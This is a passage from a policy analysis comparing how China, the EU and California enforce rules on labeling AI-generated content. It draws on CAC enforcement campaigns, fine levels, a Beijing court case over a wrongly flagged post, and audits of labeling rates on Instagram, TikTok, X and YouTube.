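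The EU and California have moved faster than China on safety, at least for advanced models. The EU has had binding duties on severe risks since August 2025, and California since January 2026. China has published warnings and guidance about the same risks but has no comparable binding duty in force. The EU's lead on these duties is already 16 months, longer than the 11 months by which the Measures preceded Article 50.

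That lead may not last. China already makes companies go through the CAC before they launch a public chatbot, and the agency could add tests for dangerous capabilities to that process without waiting for the comprehensive law. It would also have to extend the process to in-house models, and the November announcement doesn't commit it to either step.

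## How enforcement compares in China, the European Union and the United States

The EU can fine a company far more for a missing AI label than California can, and probably more than China can. But China has had more time to enforce its current rules, which had applied for 15 months by early December 2026, compared with four months for those of the EU and California.

### What a missing label can cost

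| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 algorithm provisions | CAC and other authorities | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | European Commission, for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| California's SB 942, as passed in 2024 | State attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |

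In California, a single breach lasting a year would cost a company about $1.8 million. A large developer could easily afford that, but a fine of 3% of turnover would hurt it. The 6% fine is harder to apply to labels, because the Digital Services Act does not strictly require them. The Commission would have to show that the platform had failed to reduce a systemic risk, and a missing label would be only part of the evidence. The US federal government has no labeling mandate.

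China's maximum fine is less certain than it appears in the table, because the Measures set no fines of their own and the authorities have to rely on other laws. When the CAC acted against three ByteDance products in April 2026, it cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 rules on generative AI and the Measures, according to the technology news site TechNode. Of the three, only the Cybersecurity Law sets fines. Since January 2026 its maximum has been 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but only for the most serious breaches. TechNode does not say which provision the products broke, so it is unclear whether a missing label could lead to a fine of that size.

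China's main deterrent may be the CAC's power to order an app offline without going to court, which for a small developer is probably worse than a 100,000 yuan fine. California's enforcers have to file a civil suit. ChinaTalk's February 2026 newsletter article *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* predicts that EU enforcement will vary among member states.

Western regulators have also had very little time to act. By 5 December, EU authorities had been able to enforce machine-readable marking on most well-known generators for only three days, since the end of the grace period. California's duties for platforms do not start until January 2027. Even a lack of any Western fines at this point would be little evidence of how strict the EU or California will be.

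### China's enforcement record

Within three months of the Measures taking effect, the CAC had acted against apps that broke them. On 25 November 2025 it announced warnings, orders to fix the problems and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

In February 2026, shortly before the Lunar New Year, the CAC announced a much larger operation against users. It reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. Officials presented this as a campaign against unlabeled AI content, but TechNode lists fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents among the violations, and many of these posts would have been illegal even if labeled.

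The April case involved the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the character chat app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). All three belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest internet companies, which suggests that size does not protect a company from the CAC. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel". Jiang does not specify how many people were punished, what their penalties were or whether anyone paid a fine, and does not describe the labeling failures.

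One reported total is limited to labeling violations. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts by early May. The entry is a summary tagged "AI generated," so it is weak evidence for such a large number.

Also in May, the CAC began requiring creators to choose a category before publishing a short video, according to China Daily's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The choices include AI-generated content, fiction, marketing, reposts and personal opinion. Someone who films a real event can select "no label required", which viewers do not see. Someone intent on deceiving viewers can select it too, but the new step should remind people who would otherwise forget to declare their use of AI.

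The CAC tested the short-video labels with 12 companies before extending them to all platforms, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026). Platforms had until the end of May to add the labeling function and until December to clear up unlabeled videos, including those already in their libraries. In announcing the change, the CAC also reported that the authorities had removed over 520,000 illegal short videos and penalized more than 68,000 accounts since January. Those figures include staged scenes, which need not involve AI.

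The largest total came in September, from a campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. This total is also the least informative about labels, because the campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. One of the CAC's examples was sites hosting AI characters with sexually explicit profiles, which would have been illegal even with a label. The totals may also overlap, so adding them together could count some cases twice.

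The most detailed labeling case, a small one, was the ninth in a list of ten recent enforcement cases that the CAC published on 15 September. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside the messaging service WeChat, that offered AI chat and image generation with no explicit labels, no metadata and no label on exported files. The company had also skipped a required security assessment. The authorities ordered the mini-program offline. Six of the ten cases ended in fines, all for poor security or mishandled personal data, but the CAC mentioned no fine in the labeling case.

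OCPL found that the CAC concentrates on whether companies comply with the technical rules, while the Ministry of Public Security punishes people who use AI to spread false news. It is unclear how the two refer cases to each other. On 30 November 2026, police in Sichuan announced administrative penalties against five people, according to 正北方网's *四川公安公布5起使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言典型案例* (2026). One had faked a flood in a park and another a building collapse. A third had made a video of a man in a Red Army cap dancing with a cartoonish pig. The police treated the video as an insult to revolutionary martyrs, so a label would probably not have spared him a penalty. The announcement does not mention missing labels in any of the five cases.

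### Why the official counts do not show coverage

The best measure of whether the rules work is coverage, the share of content requiring a label that actually has one. None of the very large figures published by the Chinese authorities is a coverage rate.

Yu Yonghe of the CAC gave the first set of figures in February 2026, as "preliminary statistics" for the first four months. He reported that major AI services had labeled more than 150 billion items and that major platforms had added notices to more than 220 million, according to the translation at Geopolitechs. Beijing's internet regulator released the second set on the rules' first anniversary. It counted 597 billion items labeled at generation and more than 800 million on platforms, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). The second set covers only 68 companies in Beijing, so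 comparing it with Yu's figures does not give a growth rate.

In both sets, AI services labeled roughly 700 times as many items as platforms did. Most of the gap probably consists of chatbot answers and discarded drafts that nobody posted, rather than posted items that platforms failed to label.

Neither set includes the number of posts that should have carried a notice, which is needed to calculate coverage. Yu's 220 million would mean coverage of up to 88% if that number was 250 million in the first four months, but at most 11% if it was 2 billion. The count of labels can also rise while coverage falls, if the amount of AI content grows faster. The count also includes any notices that platforms put on human work by mistake.

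Yu also cites a survey by the secretariat of TC260, the committee that wrote the practice guides for the Measures. One month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels effectively alerted them to AI content. Yu does not give the sample size. The survey is decent evidence that the labels are visible, but it doesn't measure how many labels are missing, because someone fooled by an unlabeled video would not know to report it.

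### Missing labels and false alarms in China

Two outside reviews found many unlabeled AI videos on Chinese platforms. In February 2026, ChinaTalk reported an "abundance" of them, including videos of invented ancient towns and landscapes that looked real enough for the writer's mother to ask whether he had been there. In early June, after the CAC began another campaign, Qian of OCPL still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on the social network Rednote (Xiaohongshu) and on WeChat's video channels.

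The reviews suggest several reasons. Videos from foreign generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are popular in China, but their makers do not have to write metadata in the Chinese format. Some clips mix real footage with AI edits, such as a real hill under artificial clouds, and it's hard to tell whether those need a label. People can also remove labels, deliberately or by accident, before a video reaches a platform. ChinaTalk adds that platforms compete fiercely and none wants to be the strictest.

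Some videos lack a visible label because their makers paid to have it left off. OCPL reports that Jimeng puts visible watermarks on free users' output but not on paying subscribers'. The Article 9 waiver permits this under certain conditions. Jimeng was one of the three products in the April case, but the published accounts do not link the case to the paid option.

The 543,000 items removed in February equal about 0.4% of one day's video uploads on the Chinese internet, which OCPL puts at more than 130 million. ChinaTalk makes a similar comparison using upload figures for TikTok and Meta, and calls the removals "a drop in the bucket". These comparisons are a little unfair to the CAC, because most uploads are presumably real footage that needs no label, and penalties can also deter people whose videos stay up.

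Platforms also act on their own initiative, sometimes on a larger scale than the state. Rednote handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, according to OCPL, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. Qian attributes this to Rednote's business, which depends on users feeling that they are interacting with people. A platform that depends only on traffic may instead have an incentive to tolerate such accounts and posts.

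Stricter detection also leads platforms to flag human work as AI. Rednote and Weibo users complain that posts they wrote themselves from popular templates are labeled as AI. Digital artists get flagged so often that some now livestream their drawing to prove that a person is doing the work.

京报网's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) reports that a user it calls Xiao Tang sued a platform after it decided that a short written answer he posted contained unlabeled AI content. The platform had hidden the answer and barred him from posting for a day, and he had appealed to the platform without success. The platform told the Beijing Internet Court that both software and human reviewers had identified the text as AI-made, but refused to explain how, citing technical secrets.

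The court ruled against the platform and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. The judge reasoned that a person who types a quick answer has no drafts to show, while the platform controls the detection tool and can explain its result. The ruling gives wrongly flagged users an argument that the Measures do not. But it rests on the contract between user and platform, and few people will sue over a hidden post.

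Platforms outside China also commonly don't disclose how they detect AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Only a minority of the platforms described how they identify AI content, according to a summary by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

### Audits of Western platforms

The evidence is better on how often Western platforms miss AI content. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for 15 words linked to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five linked to AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then examined a random 500 of the posts by hand, using the European Commission's guidelines to decide what counted as a deepfake.

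The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of which came from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in this subset had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is so small that, even if the 43 were a random draw, the true labeling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

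In a second test, on 21 September, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files without declaring them as AI-generated and checked for labels a day later. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of their AI origin.

| Platform | Uploads labeled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
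| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

This was an easy test, since most of the files contained origin information that any software could check. The platforms still missed about two in five. Instagram's score slightly overstates its performance, because it shows some AI labels only in a post's description, where a casual viewer will not see them.

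Labeling seems to have improved during 2026. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a similar test earlier in the year with content from Meta, Google and OpenAI models. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube labeled about half of those uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different tools, so Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% may exaggerate the change. Progress has also been uneven. IPTC reports that YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models in Indicator's test, which IPTC dates to March. In September, YouTube missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

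The EU's rules may have contributed to the improvement. After an earlier audit in October 2025, Indicator suggested that poor labeling might reflect the limits of self-regulation and expected the European and Californian laws to change that. The September test came seven weeks after Article 50 began to apply, but older AI systems were still in a grace period. A repeat in 2027 would be a fairer test of the law.

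No comparable audit of Chinese platforms appears to be public. OCPL and ChinaTalk show that unlabeled videos are easy to find on Rednote, but neither took a sample, so their findings cannot be compared with the 33% or the 61%. China has visibly enforced its labeling rules more than the EU or California has enforced theirs, but it remains unproven that a larger share of AI content is labeled on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, than on TikTok.

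Some of the missing research would break the Measures, because Chinese users must declare AI content when they post it and researchers would have to upload undeclared test files. Examining 500 public posts by hand would avoid this problem.
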